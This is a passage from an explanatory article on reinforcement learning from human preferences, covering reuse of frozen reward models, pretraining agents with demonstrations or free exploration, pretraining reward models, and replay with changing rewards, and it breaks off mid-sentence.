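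Longer training improved the original agents, but new agents trained on the resulting reward models did worse. With 8 million steps, the original agent was already running well when most of the labels arrived, so nearly all the clips showed good running. With 1 million steps, the clips covered everything from stumbling to running. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward models from the longer runs had overfitted to good behaviour and gave poor guidance to an untrained agent, which needs rewards for the kinds of stumbling that lead towards running.

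An agent that improves quickly between batches of labels makes the best use of a small budget, but the reward model can then learn little about how to reach good behavior. The effect isn't universal. In a small grid world where an agent had to reach one corner, training the original agent for longer didn't noticeably harm new agents.

A second grid world showed how a reward model behaves where it has no labels. The grid had an inside half and an outside half, joined by a narrow gap, and rewarded the agent for staying inside. The original agents did stay inside, so few clips showed the outside half. The reward model's outputs there were close to arbitrary, and some were higher than any reward inside. McKinney and colleagues call these "reward delusions". With a single reward model, some new agents did far better than the originals, but almost as many did far worse, earning close to nothing.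 With the average of five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as its original, because the five models rarely made the same large mistake in the same place.

The ensemble made almost no difference to the original agents. Most researchers test only the original agents, so they would have concluded that the ensemble was useless. McKinney and colleagues therefore argue that papers on reward learning should also report how new agents perform.

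Later results are less discouraging. Metcalf and colleagues froze reward models trained with *PEBBLE* and trained new agents on them. On the four-legged walking task, the new agents did worse than, as well as or better than the originals, depending on the number of labels. Reward models that had also learned to predict what happens next in the environment worked better for this purpose. With more than 200 labels, new agents on that task outperformed the originals and learned faster than agents trained on the true reward. On the two-legged walker, however, new agents usually did slightly worse than the originals with either kind of reward model. Metcalf and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting.

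Starting from a human-written reward also seems to help. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues started with a flawed reward formula and used comparisons to learn a correction to it. They then trained new agents on the corrected rewards in simulations of motorway traffic, pandemic restrictions and insulin treatment. The results were near-optimal in all three, probably because the formula still supplies a sensible reward in many situations that the labels don't cover. But when they trained the insulin agents for much longer than during reward learning, performance got worse. They advise training a new agent for the same number of steps as the original, which rules out training a stronger agent on the reward model, one of the main reasons to reuse it.

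All of these tests used synthetic teachers and fairly simple tasks, so they don't show how often a reward model trained by real people would fail, but they do make it unsafe to assume that such a model will work. The frozen models in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye came from Ibarz and colleagues' best runs, which used 6,800 labels each.

Someone who needs only one agent for one environment can avoid the problem by keeping the agent and discarding the reward model. McKinney and colleagues accept this as a practical solution but object to calling it reward learning, because the labels have produced a policy but nothing that can train another. A more cautious plan for a new agent is to keep the old labels and collect more as it learns, so that raters can catch new loopholes. This saves less labeling, and none of these experiments measured how few new labels would be enough.

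## How does pretraining the agent save labels?

An untrained agent acts more or less at random. A simulated four-legged robot, for example, twitches and falls over in one clip and does much the same in the next. A rater has little basis for choosing between them, and the reward model learns little from the choice because neither clip contains anything like walking. In *PEBBLE*, Lee and colleagues argue that this is why an agent that starts from scratch needs so many labels before it makes any progress.

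The problem is worst in games where points are rare and most early comparisons are ties. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a room full of hazards and fetch a key before scoring, and random play almost never reaches the key.

People also make more mistakes when clips look alike. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) showed people pairs of clips with known true returns and asked which showed the task done better, for example which simulated runner ran faster. People's answers matched the true returns less often when the two returns were closer.

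Pretraining teaches the agent behaviors worth comparing before people are asked to compare them. The agent can learn these behaviors by imitating a person who knows the task or by exploring on its own without a task.

### Copying a demonstrator

Ibarz and colleagues began each Atari run with recordings of an expert game tester playing the game. Their agent used a network that estimates, for every possible action, how much reward will follow, and it normally chose the action with the highest estimate. Training went as follows:

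1. The agent trains on the recordings alone, for 20,000 small batches.
2. It plays the game, and the annotator compares 500 pairs of clips from this play.
3. In some experiments, the software adds 1,000 automatic labels that prefer the demonstrator's clips to the agent's.
4. The reward model trains on all these labels.
5. The agent trains on the recordings again, for 60,000 batches, with rewards from the reward model.
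6. The usual loop of playing, labelling and training begins.

The imitation in steps 1 and 5 comes from an extra loss that applies only to the recordings. This loss pushes the estimate for the demonstrator's action at least 1 above that for every other action. If the network estimates 0.4 for the demonstrator's action and 0.2 for the best alternative, the agent would already choose the demonstrator's action, but training keeps widening the gap because it is less than 1.

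The agent goes through the recordings twice because its estimates also have to fit the rewards. The estimate for an action should equal the reward for that step plus the discounted estimate for what comes next. During the first pass, the reward model is untrained and outputs small random numbers, so training the estimates to fit the rewards adds mostly noise. This training becomes useful only in the second pass, after the first labels have trained the reward model.

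The recordings stay in the replay buffer for the whole run, while the agent's own oldest experience eventually drops out. The imitation loss also stays on, so it keeps pulling the agent towards the demonstrator's choices.

The automatic labels in step 3 take no human time beyond recording the demonstrations. The software matches each clip from the first 500 pairs with a random clip from the demonstrations and records the demonstration as the better one. Two clips per pair make 1,000 labels, which would take a person about 80 minutes at 750 labels an hour. Most of these labels should be right, because the agent is usually much worse than the demonstrator at this stage. Some may be wrong, since a demonstrator also has dull moments and makes mistakes.

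### What demonstrations did on nine Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues trained agents for 50 million steps on each of nine games. They tried label budgets of 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. For each budget they compared agents that learned from preferences alone with agents that also had demonstrations, with and without the automatic labels. Another set of agents only imitated the demonstrations. A synthetic teacher gave the labels in most experiments, with three runs of each.

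The table gives the scores with 6,800 synthetic labels. The agents with demonstrations also had the automatic labels. The playing time assumes 15 steps a second.

| Game | Recorded play | Demonstrator's average score | Agent with demonstrations | Agent without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 43 min | 16,204 | 4,100 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 12 min | 38 | 85 | 100 |
| Enduro | 47 min | 641 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
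| Hero | 37 min | 71,023 | 35,000 | no gain from more labels |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 20 min | 33,220 | 3,000 | no progress |
| Pong | 20 min | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 12 min | 72,415 | 52,000 | no progress |
| Qbert | 84 min | 89,210 | 14,000 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 64 min | 74,374 | 500 | 1,000 |

Demonstrations made the biggest difference in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where agents trained on preferences alone made no progress no matter how many labels they received. In Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,133 labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, improved performance significantly, and half of them worked about as well as the full set.

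Preferences also helped, as agents trained on both demonstrations and preferences beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye. In six of the nine games, they did so even with the smallest label budget. In Private Eye, adding preferences to the demonstrations made performance much worse unless automatic labels were also included. Ordinary labels in that game are mostly ties, while automatic labels always mark one clip as better.

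The human annotators in these experiments tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere new. This could have guided its exploration, but it led to what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", places where the agent got stuck repeating something useless because the reward model had learned to value it. A recording shows a whole route to the points, which is hard to convey by choosing between clips of under two seconds.

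Demonstrations also didn't make up for poor labels. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents given demonstrations did clearly worse with human labels than with synthetic ones. The annotator marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score doesn't penalise dying, and the agent became passive. Ordinary labelling mistakes also did more harm in this game than in the others.

### When the demonstrator plays badly

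In Enduro, demonstrations made the agent worse. The demonstrator averaged 641 points, which every trained agent beat, so the imitation loss kept pulling the agents towards worse driving than their own. Extra labels raised the score only for agents trained without demonstrations.

Ibarz and colleagues tried to remedy this by phasing out the imitation loss after the early part of training. This helped in Enduro, but scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye fell as the loss faded, so those agents still needed the demonstrations well into training. Someone who doesn't know in advance which kind of game they have can't tell which setting to use.

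A weak demonstrator isn't always harmful. In Pong, the recorded player lost by 8 points on average, but agents that started from those recordings still won by 19. This may be because Pong needs very little synthetic feedback, with or without demonstrations.

Automatic labels have the same weakness. A strong Breakout player tunnels through the side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it and clears the bricks. The demonstrator never did this. Labels that preferred the demonstrator's clips lowered the agents' scores in Breakout but made no significant difference in most games.

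The method can also fail because of details unrelated to how well anyone plays. The researchers blacked out the on-screen score so that the agent couldn't read its reward from it. At one point, the blacked-out area in the recordings was slightly misaligned with the one the agent saw during play. This alone cut scores to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations. Adding noise and regularisation to make the agent less sensitive only hurt performance.

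### Does the demonstrator's time cancel the saving?

Ibarz and colleagues report that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Their main comparison across games counts only labels, but an appendix adds the time people spent demonstrating each game.

Counting the time spent recording demonstrations is a modest correction. All nine sets of recordings together come to about 5.6 hours. The longest, for Qbert, is 84 minutes, which is enough time to give about 1,050 labels. With 1,133 labels, the total human time for Qbert is about 2.9 hours, against 9.1 hours for 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. The saving shrinks from a factor of six to three, which is still large. In Montezuma's Revenge, the 20 minutes of play would have been enough time for only about 250 labels, and without demonstrations the agent made no progress with any number of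 labels up to 6,800.

Playing time still understates the effort behind a demonstration, because it leaves out the time the tester spent getting good at the games and the effort of finding someone that skilled. A rater needs far less practice than a demonstrator.

The choice of games is a bigger reason to be cautious about the "half" figure. Ibarz and colleagues added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye to the set because those games are hard to explore without demonstrations. Among the other six, demonstrations gave a large benefit only in Qbert. They worsened results in Enduro and possibly in Seaquest, and made no significant difference in Beamrider, Breakout or Pong. So the evidence supports demonstrations for tasks where random behaviour almost never reaches anything worth rewarding, but they may save no labels on other tasks.

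### Exploring without a task

Demonstrating tasks on robots with many joints is hard, so in *PEBBLE* Lee and colleagues replaced demonstrations with a period of free exploration. The agent gets a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, where a state is a combination of joint angles, speeds and so on.

The aim is to spread the agent's visits widely over the possible states. A standard measure of spread is entropy,

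$$\mathcal{H}(s) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(s)\right]$$

where $p(s)$ is how densely the agent's visits cluster around the state $s$. Rarely visited states have a small $p(s)$, so they contribute a large $-\log p(s)$. The agent can't calculate $p(s)$ directly, but it can estimate it from the states in its replay buffer. If the stored states near $s$ are far apart, the agent has seldom been there.

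On a line the estimate is easy to derive. Suppose the buffer holds $N$ states and the $k$-th nearest one to $s$ is at distance $d$. Then about $k$ of the $N$ states lie within an interval of length $2d$, so the density is roughly $k/(2Nd)$, and

$$-\log p(s) \approx \log d + \log\frac{2N}{k}$$

The last term is the same for every state, so it makes no difference to which state looks best. That leaves a very simple reward,

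$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest stored state to the current one. With more dimensions, the interval becomes a ball and $\log d$ is multiplied by the number of dimensions, which again changes only the scale. Lee and colleagues divide the reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation anyway.

If an agent on a line has visited positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and $k$ is 2, its reward for moving to a new position depends on the distance from there to the second-nearest visited position.

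| New position | Distance to second-nearest stored position | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 11 | 8 | 2.08 |

Position 11 has the highest reward, even though the agent has already visited 10, right next to it. With $k=1$ the distance would be 1 and the reward 0, so that single visit would have made the area look familiar. Once the agent has also stored 10.5 and 11.5, the reward for returning to 11 drops to −0.69, the same as for staying at 1.5, where stored positions are crowded together, so the agent has a reason to go somewhere else.

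*PEBBLE* pretrains the agent for 10,000 steps before anyone answers a question. That is about ten episodes on the walking and running tasks, and half the interval between two labelling sessions. Lee and colleagues count these steps in their results, so the savings they report don't come from uncounted training.

After pretraining, the first clips people see come from a robot that has tried many positions and movements. The policy has also had some practice controlling the robot's body, and an off-policy agent can keep learning from the stored exploration data once a reward model can score it.

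### The same pretraining for an on-policy agent

Lee and colleagues also let Preference PPO, the main method they compared against, explore without labels. Preference PPO is their version of the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues, using the newer on-policy algorithm PPO. They tested on a two-legged runner, a two-legged walker and a four-legged walker, with labels from a synthetic teacher, and ran each experiment ten times.

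Lee and colleagues report that pretraining improved Preference PPO on the walker and the four-legged robot, where it did better with the same number of labels and reached a higher final level. They claim no such improvement for the two-legged runner. Preference PPO doesn't keep old experience, so better first clips and a better starting policy are enough to produce the benefit. *PEBBLE* can also reuse the exploration data later, and on the four-legged task pretraining improved its results beyond what relabelling had already achieved.

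In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues pretrained every agent with free exploration, including those that trained on the true reward. Preference PPO explored for 32,000 steps and *PEBBLE* for 10,000. *PEBBLE* still performed better in most of the environments, so pretraining can't be the whole reason for its lead. Pretraining every agent is fair to the competing methods, but it leaves no agent without pretraining to compare against, so the results can't show how many labels pretraining saves.

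Later work has mostly kept label-free exploration as a default. *PRIMT* (2025) builds all the methods it compares on *PEBBLE*, including its exploration phase, and *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) uses the same nearest-neighbour reward to prepare a policy for flying. Comparisons between methods that all explore this way don't show whether a particular task needs it.

A synthetic teacher can correctly rank two almost identical clips, but a person often can't, as the human test by Mu and colleagues confirms. If exploration makes clips easier to tell apart, people should gain more from it than these experiments with synthetic teachers suggest.

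### Varied states are not always varied behaviour

Mu and colleagues doubt that pretraining makes clips easier to tell apart. Exploration rewards the agent for reaching unusual states, and a robot can reach many of these by flailing in slightly different ways. Two clips of flailing may show very different joint angles and still look equally bad to a rater.

Their alternative is to pretrain the agent on a set of skills. The policy receives an extra input $z$, which selects a skill, and its reward is

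$$r^{\text{int}} = \log q(s \mid z) - \log p(s)$$

Here $q(s \mid z)$ is a learned estimate of how likely the state is under skill $z$, and $p(s)$ is how common that state is overall. The reward is high for states that are typical of the current skill and rare otherwise. If one skill starts to produce crawling and another rolling, the agent gets more reward for making them more distinct. The software can then show people one clip of each skill.

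Mu and colleagues tested this with a synthetic teacher that answers at random when the two full runs behind the clips have nearly equal returns, meaning they differ by less than 10%, 20% or 30% of the agent's recent average return. Their method beat *PEBBLE* and several of its successors on most of the tasks, and the older methods sometimes failed altogether. But the method also picks its comparisons differently and generates extra labels from the reward model's confident predictions, so the gain can't all be credited to the skills. The teacher also makes exactly the kind of mistake the method is designed to avoid.

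### When the explorer forgets where it has been

The example on the line suggests another weakness of the reward for novelty. Once a place becomes familiar, the agent has a reason to leave it, so it may visit everywhere during training and still finish with a policy that goes to only a few places.

In *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026) measured this in a small U-shaped maze. They trained agents with several exploration rewards for 250,000 steps, then ran each final policy 50 times and recorded how much of the maze it covered. A policy that moved at random covered 76%. One trained with a nearest-neighbour reward, from the same family as the one in *PEBBLE*, covered 65%. Two other well-known exploration methods covered 48% and 20%.

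So an agent with 250,000 steps of practice at exploring could explore less than one with no practice. For the nearest-neighbour method, the gap isn't large compared with the variation between runs, which was about 12 percentage points. Random movement also covers three-quarters of the maze floor, so there is little need to learn to explore it. The test used no labels, so it doesn't measure how much pretraining reduces or increases the number needed.

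A skill-based method did better, reaching 82% coverage when the agent received its position and speed as numbers, but only 20% when it had to work from images. The method that Pratticò and colleagues propose covered more than 80% with either input. It directly optimises how widely the final policy spreads its visits, instead of rewarding novelty during training. They have tried it only on simple mazes with a few discrete actions, so it isn't yet a replacement for the exploration phase on a robot with many joints.

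This failure should matter less to *PEBBLE* than to Preference PPO. Pratticò and colleagues point out that the stored data can be varied even when the final policy isn't, and that a later reward can use that data if it can be computed for old experience. A reward model can compute rewards for old experience. An on-policy agent such as Preference PPO carries only the final policy forward, so it should suffer more if that policy no longer explores most of the maze. None of these studies tested that difference directly.

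### Large spaces and real robots

Even a good explorer can see only a tiny part of a large space. If we divide each joint's range into ten intervals, a robot with ten joints has ten billion combinations of positions, and in 10,000 steps it can visit at most 10,000 of them. Whether those include the useful ones depends on the task. Falling, rolling and getting up again may well include some of the movements needed for walking. A long sequence of exact moves, like the route to the key in Montezuma's Revenge, is much less likely to turn up by chance.

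The published tests of *PEBBLE* mostly avoid this difficulty. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues chose tasks in which the robot receives its joint positions as numbers and the true reward arrives at nearly every step. They left out camera images and rare rewards because these add problems with perception and exploration. On Atari, demonstrations helped most when rewards were rare. These studies never compared demonstrations with free exploration on the same task, so there is no good basis for saying that either saves more labels in general.

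Covering everything evenly is also a strange goal for an agent whose teacher already has a task in mind. *SEMDICE* (2025) proposes another way to spread visits evenly, to prepare the agent for later tasks whose rewards are still unknown. But a person who wants a robot to open a drawer doesn't need it to explore every corner of the room. *SENIOR* (2025) therefore uses preferences to steer exploration towards states that are both unfamiliar and likely to please the rater. This can cut wasted movement, but it needs some labels to start, so it can't solve the problem of the first clips.

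On a physical robot, free exploration may be dangerous as well as wasteful. At 20 steps a second, 10,000 steps take only about eight minutes, but during that time the robot is rewarded for doing things it has never done before. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* warns that early exploration may expose users or hardware to unsafe behaviour. Recorded data can replace this exploration. *UBP2* mentions MoP-RL, which uses human demonstrations and a pretrained model of the robot's surroundings before any reward learning begins. However, the demonstrations again require someone who can do the task.

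*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* faces the same conflict. It collects only one new stretch of behaviour per round because it is intended for real robots, yet the first 9,000 of its 100,000 steps are unguided exploration. Without those steps, the first comparisons would all come from roughly one attempt at the task. The paper acknowledges the conflict and keeps the exploration because its experiments run in simulation. It suggests that a shorter exploration phase might be enough, but doesn't test one.

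## Can the reward model itself be pretrained?

Exploration and demonstrations give the agent a head start, but the reward model still begins with random weights. It has to use a few hundred labels to learn both how to recognise what happens in a clip and which of those things people like. Only the second really needs human feedback, so researchers have tried to teach the reward model the first in advance, using earlier tasks, unlabelled experience or, when the behaviour is text, a language model.

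### Training on earlier tasks

Data from training a robot arm to open windows and close drawers could help it learn to handle doors. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) pretrained reward models on ten simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World collection, then adapted them to new tasks.

The obvious approach is to fit one reward model to all the old labels together. But a clip of a drawer sliding shut is good if the task is to close it and bad if the task is to open it. A model fitted to both sets of labels would end up indifferent. Hejna and Sadigh instead used meta-learning, which trains a model to pick up new tasks quickly. Their algorithm, MAML, searches for starting weights from which a little training produces a good model for whichever task comes up. If ψ stands for the weights and $L_i$ for the cross-entropy loss on the labels of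 old task $i$, MAML minimises

$$\sum_i L_i\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla L_i(\psi)\big)$$

The expression in brackets is the weights after one training step of size α on task $i$. Because MAML measures the loss after that step, the starting weights may rank clips badly as long as one step corrects the ranking. In the drawer example, useful starting weights would already make the predicted reward depend on how far open the drawer is, and a few labels would determine whether opening it further raises or lowers the reward.

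Training on the new task then follows *PEBBLE*, except that whenever new labels arrive, the software resets the reward model to its pretrained weights and adapts it again to all the labels collected so far. Continuing from the current weights worked less well on the robot-arm tasks, though it generally still beat no pretraining.

Hejna and Sadigh tested six new tasks with a synthetic teacher, using a twentieth of the largest label budgets in *PEBBLE*. The budgets were 200 labels for closing a window or a door, 500 for unlocking a door or pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer and 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole. On every task except button pressing, the agents performed as well as agents trained on the true reward. *PEBBLE* learned nothing useful with the same small budgets. On three of the tasks, halving the number of labels made almost no difference.

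The saving depends on how closely the new task resembles the old ones. In another test, a simulated two-legged runner had to run at 1.5 metres per second, using a reward model pretrained on ten other speeds between 0.25 and 2.75. About 100 labels were enough to learn the task, while *PEBBLE* still fell far short with 1,000. The new speed lay between two of the pretraining speeds, so this test was about as favourable as possible.

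Hejna and Sadigh expect that training from scratch would work better than adapting a pretrained reward model when the new task is very unlike the old ones. They saw a mild version of this problem when a person labelled clips of a robot arm closing a door. The arm can close the door by slamming into it, and *PEBBLE* made some progress that way. The pretrained reward model gave higher reward to grasping the handle first, which the task didn't require.

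### Borrowing labels for a new task

The ten earlier tasks supplied far more labels than people could have given. *PrefO2O* tested the same meta-learning method with 100 human labels on each of two or three earlier tasks and another 100 on the new task, and the method did poorly throughout.

*PrefO2O* proposes a different method for these small numbers, which uses no labels on the new task at all:

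1. One network turns each clip into a vector, a short list of numbers, and a reward model learns from the old labels to score these vectors.
2. For each labelled pair, the software subtracts one clip's vector from the other's. A second network compresses these differences so that pairs from different tasks overlap but still show which clip people preferred.
3. On the new task, the software compresses pairs of the agent's clips in the same way and matches them with old labelled pairs. The matching technique, optimal transport, looks for old pairs that have a similar position relative to their neighbours.
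4. Each new pair takes the label that most of its matches favour, and the reward model continues training on these borrowed labels.

Borrowed labels can be wrong, so each one gets a weight. Suppose the matches that favour the first clip carry 80% of the total strength. The label's weight is then $0.8 \times e^{-d/\bar d}$, where $d$ is the second network's error in reconstructing the new pair and $\bar d$ is its average error on the old pairs. If the two errors are equal, the weight is 0.8 × 0.37, or about 0.29. If the new pair's error is three times the average, the weight drops to about 0.04, so the label hardly affects training.

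In simulations of seven robot-arm tasks and a two-legged walker, agents trained this way matched or beat agents trained on synthetic labels for the new task. On a physical arm, policies trained in simulation stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10. Performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points when the old labels came from a different robot. Removing the pretrained reward model but keeping the borrowed labels slowed learning mainly at the start, and in several tasks the agent caught up later. Pretraining the reward model therefore seems to save training time more than it improves the final policy.

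These results are impressive, but with no labels on the new task, a person can't tell the agent how that task differs. In *PrefO2O*'s analysis, the learned preferences mainly tracked progress towards the object and, more weakly, direct paths and smooth movements. These qualities are useful in almost any robot-arm task. Someone who wants the drawer left half open would still have to convey that, and the paper leaves open how to handle preferences that appear in none of the earlier tasks.

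### Predicting what happens next

The agent's own experience is another source of training data, even if nobody has worked on a similar task. Fifty labels on pairs of 50-step clips cover at most 5,000 steps. Metcalf and colleagues' agents explored for 9,000 steps before the first label and took many more afterwards.

To use all those steps, Metcalf and colleagues divided the reward model into two parts. The larger part turns an observation and an action into a vector, and a single layer turns that vector into a reward. A small extra network uses the same vector to predict the next observation's vector. Training this prediction needs no labels, so it can use everything in the replay buffer. This training happens before each labelling session, and the labels are then used to train the reward. It is pretraining only at the first session, since the vectors continue to improve throughout the run.

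A model that learns to predict outcomes should assign similar vectors to actions with similar results. If a walker can regain its balance with either leg, a label favouring one recovery can then also raise the reward for the other. An ordinary reward model would need labels to learn that the two are equivalent.

The network can make prediction trivial by giving every observation the same vector, which researchers call collapse. Metcalf and colleagues tried two versions. One only pulls the predicted vector towards the correct one. The other, called contrastive, also requires the network to pick out the correct vector from those of other steps, which is impossible if they are all the same.

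The table shows the agents' returns divided by those of an agent trained on the true reward, averaged over training and over ten runs with a synthetic teacher.

| Task | Labels | *PEBBLE* | With direct prediction | With contrastive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Two-legged walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Four-legged walker | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
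| Four-legged walker | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Two-legged runner | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Two-legged runner | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Arm pressing a button | 2,500 | 0.37 | collapsed | 0.49 |
| Arm pressing a button | 10,000 | 0.66 | collapsed | 0.65 |
| Arm sweeping an object | 2,500 | 0.15 | collapsed | 0.21 |
| Arm sweeping an object | 10,000 | 0.28 | collapsed | 0.47 |

Metcalf and colleagues describe this as a tenfold reduction in labels, from 500 to 50. On these figures, 50 labels fully match 500 only for the four-legged walker, and only with direct prediction. The other two walking and running tasks come fairly close, at 0.66 against 0.74 and 0.70 against 0.86. The improvement over *PEBBLE* with the same 50 labels is large in all three tasks, provided one picks the right version.

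The gains are smaller on the robot-arm tasks, where the agent still needs thousands of labels. Successive observations of a slow-moving arm are nearly identical, so the network learns little from predicting the next one. The gains are also generally smaller with the on-policy Preference PPO, which learns slowly and therefore produces more repetitive experience.

### Preparing a policy for many possible rewards

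*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent without a separate reward model. It starts with 5 million stored steps for each simulated robot, collected by an exploration program that had no task. The agent learns only from these steps and never acts in the environment during training.

Before any labels arrive, a network learns to turn each state $s$ into a vector $B(s)$. The aim is for any reward the person might have in mind to be roughly a weighted sum of the numbers in that vector:

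$$r(s) = z \cdot B(s)$$

A second network predicts the discounted sum of the vectors the agent will pass through if it follows the policy for a given set of weights $z$. Multiplying this sum by $z$ gives the expected return. Training can therefore cover many tasks, each defined by a different value of $z$, without anyone specifying a reward.

The labels then only have to identify the right $z$. If $\bar B_1$ and $\bar B_2$ are the average vectors over two clips, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

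$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z \cdot (\bar B_1 - \bar B_2)}}$$

Suppose each vector has only two numbers. Clip 1's vectors average (0.8, 0.1), clip 2's average (0.2, 0.6), and $z$ is currently (1, 0). The clips score 0.8 and 0.2, so the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is 0.65. If the person does prefer it, training moves $z$ in the direction of the difference between the clips, (0.6, −0.5). In practice $z$ has at most a few hundred numbers, while the Atari reward model has at least 60,000 weights. If the vectors stay fixed, the loss is also convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

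With 2,000 synthetic labels, choosing $z$ alone gave the two-legged walker an average return of 533 out of a possible 1,000 over four tasks. The best earlier method that learned from the same stored data reached 254. Using the labels to adjust the networks as well raised the average to 763. Cutting the number of labels to 200 reduced performance on the four-legged robot by only about 10%.

The method is less reliable where the stored data is sparse. In a maze with four rooms, choosing $z$ alone gave an average return of only 69, against 338 for the best earlier method. Adjusting the networks raised the average to 571, but the return for reaching the bottom-right room was still only 6. Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the exploration program, which had rarely visited that room. More labels could identify the room as desirable without showing the agent how to reach it.

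The advantage also shrank on datasets with human labels. With 200 labels on a button-pressing task, the new method had a success rate of 71%, compared with 70% for an existing method. With 100 labels on two datasets of a simulated hand turning a pen, the new method did better on one and slightly worse on the other.

### Starting from a language model

A reward model for text can start from a language model that has already been trained on an enormous amount of text. A language model turns the text so far into a vector, and its output layer turns that vector into a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To make a reward model, developers replace this layer with one that has a single output. They run the network over a question and an answer, and the output at the end of the answer is the reward.

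If the vector has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, the old output layer has about 524 million weights and the new one has 4,096. People compare two answers to the same question, and training fits their choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, using one score per answer instead of a sum over steps. Training usually adjusts the rest of the network too, but those weights start from values that are already useful.

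To predict text well, a network has to detect tone, topic and whether a sentence follows from the one before. Many of the things people care about in an answer therefore already affect the vector, and the new layer mainly has to learn from the labels how much weight to give each. A reward model that starts with random weights and receives a robot's joint angles has no comparable features to build on.

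*WorldPM* (2025) adds a training stage between the language model and the final labels. It trains models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights on about 15 million preference examples from public forums, then fine-tunes them on datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 human preferences. The extra stage improved results at all three dataset sizes, by more than 5% on many of the main tests. The smallest dataset is close in size to the 6,800 labels used in an Atari run, so the method can help with a number of labels that a small group of raters could provide.

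*WorldPM* found that reward models got steadily better at detecting deceptive features in answers as forum data and model size increased. On questions with definite answers, only the larger models improved. There was no trend with scale on subjective preferences, which were collected from a limited number of people or AI systems. One plausible reason is that a forum's average taste poorly predicts what a particular group of raters wants. If so, labels from those raters would still be necessary, however much pretraining the model received.

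Pretrained language models can't process a robot's joint angles the way they process text. Models that also take images can judge video clips, but researchers mostly use them to replace the human rater.

### Why pretrained vision did little on Atari

An Atari reward model has to learn visual features from a few thousand labels, so pretraining its visual layers should help. Ibarz and colleagues tried layers from a network trained on CIFAR, a dataset of small photographs of things such as ships and dogs, and layers with random weights. They saw slight savings in a few games. Copying the policy's visual layers into the reward model made training unstable. They report these attempts in a few sentences without figures, so the results are weak evidence against pretraining in general.

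The photographs were probably a poor match for the task, because a network can learn to tell ships from dogs without encoding exactly where a small white ball is relative to a bat. Metcalf and colleagues learned their vectors from the environment itself, and this also worked with camera images. On the walking and running tasks, their method did better with 50 labels than *PEBBLE* did with 500.

Using images from the right environment isn't enough, however. Ibarz and colleagues used a semi-supervised method to train their reward model on unlabelled game images as well as labelled ones, but this saved few labels and made training less stable. They suggest the reward may not change smoothly with what is on the screen. In Pong, a ball that just touches the bat looks almost the same as one that just misses, so a method that encourages similar outputs for similar images would blur the difference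 in reward.

A comparison by Metcalf and colleagues is consistent with this. They replaced next-observation prediction with a training task based on altered versions of the same image. On the two-legged walker, this task helped a great deal with 1,000 labels, but with 50 it raised the return only from 5.5% to 5.6% of the true-reward agent's. Predicting the next observation encourages the network to separate the hit from the miss, because the ball moves in a different direction after each.

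Pretraining may also have had less to offer on Atari. The reward model was small, with four visual layers of 16 filters each, and better vision can't add information to a comparison that a person labeled a tie.

### The cost of pretraining

The label counts for new tasks exclude the labels used in pretraining. Hejna and Sadigh pretrained on 25 variations of each of their ten tasks, with 6,000 labels per variation, for a total of 1.5 million. At 750 labels an hour, people would have needed 2,000 hours to provide them. The six new tasks together used 4,900 labels instead of 98,000. If people had provided every label, the reward model would have had to be reused on about 97 such tasks before it saved more labels than pretraining used.

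A program gave these labels, so they took no human time. But the program needed a known reward for every old task, and most of the clips came from policies that could already perform one of the tasks. If the policies are available without the rewards, Hejna and Sadigh suggest generating the labels automatically by treating the behaviour of the policy trained for a task as better than the behaviour of policies trained for other tasks.

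Pretraining on unlabelled experience requires computing and environment steps instead of old labels. Yang and colleagues needed about 20 hours of pretraining on a graphics card, then about 10 hours for each task. At $1.06 an hour, the late-2026 price of an older card, the pretraining costs about $21. That would buy roughly 2,200 simple labels at the US minimum wage, but only about 170 at $95 an hour. All tasks for the same robot can share the pretraining, so its cost per task falls as the robot learns more tasks. Collecting the 5 million steps is easy in simulation, but a physical robot taking 20 steps a second would have to explore for 69 hours.

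*UBP2* starts with no pretrained reward model and no stored experience, and describes this as a more realistic test of how many labels a method needs. That description is reasonable for the first task in a new environment, but a laboratory that has kept the policies and data from ten similar tasks already has most of what meta-learning requires.

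## How does replay reuse old experience when the reward keeps changing?

An agent can also reduce the number of labels it needs by reusing experience from its own training run. An off-policy agent can train on the steps in its replay buffer many times. When new labels change the reward model, the stored observations and actions remain accurate, but the stored rewards go out of date.

### Stale rewards

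Off-policy algorithms usually train a second network besides the policy, the critic, which takes an observation and an action and estimates the return that will follow. To train it, the algorithm draws a stored step from the buffer and computes a target,

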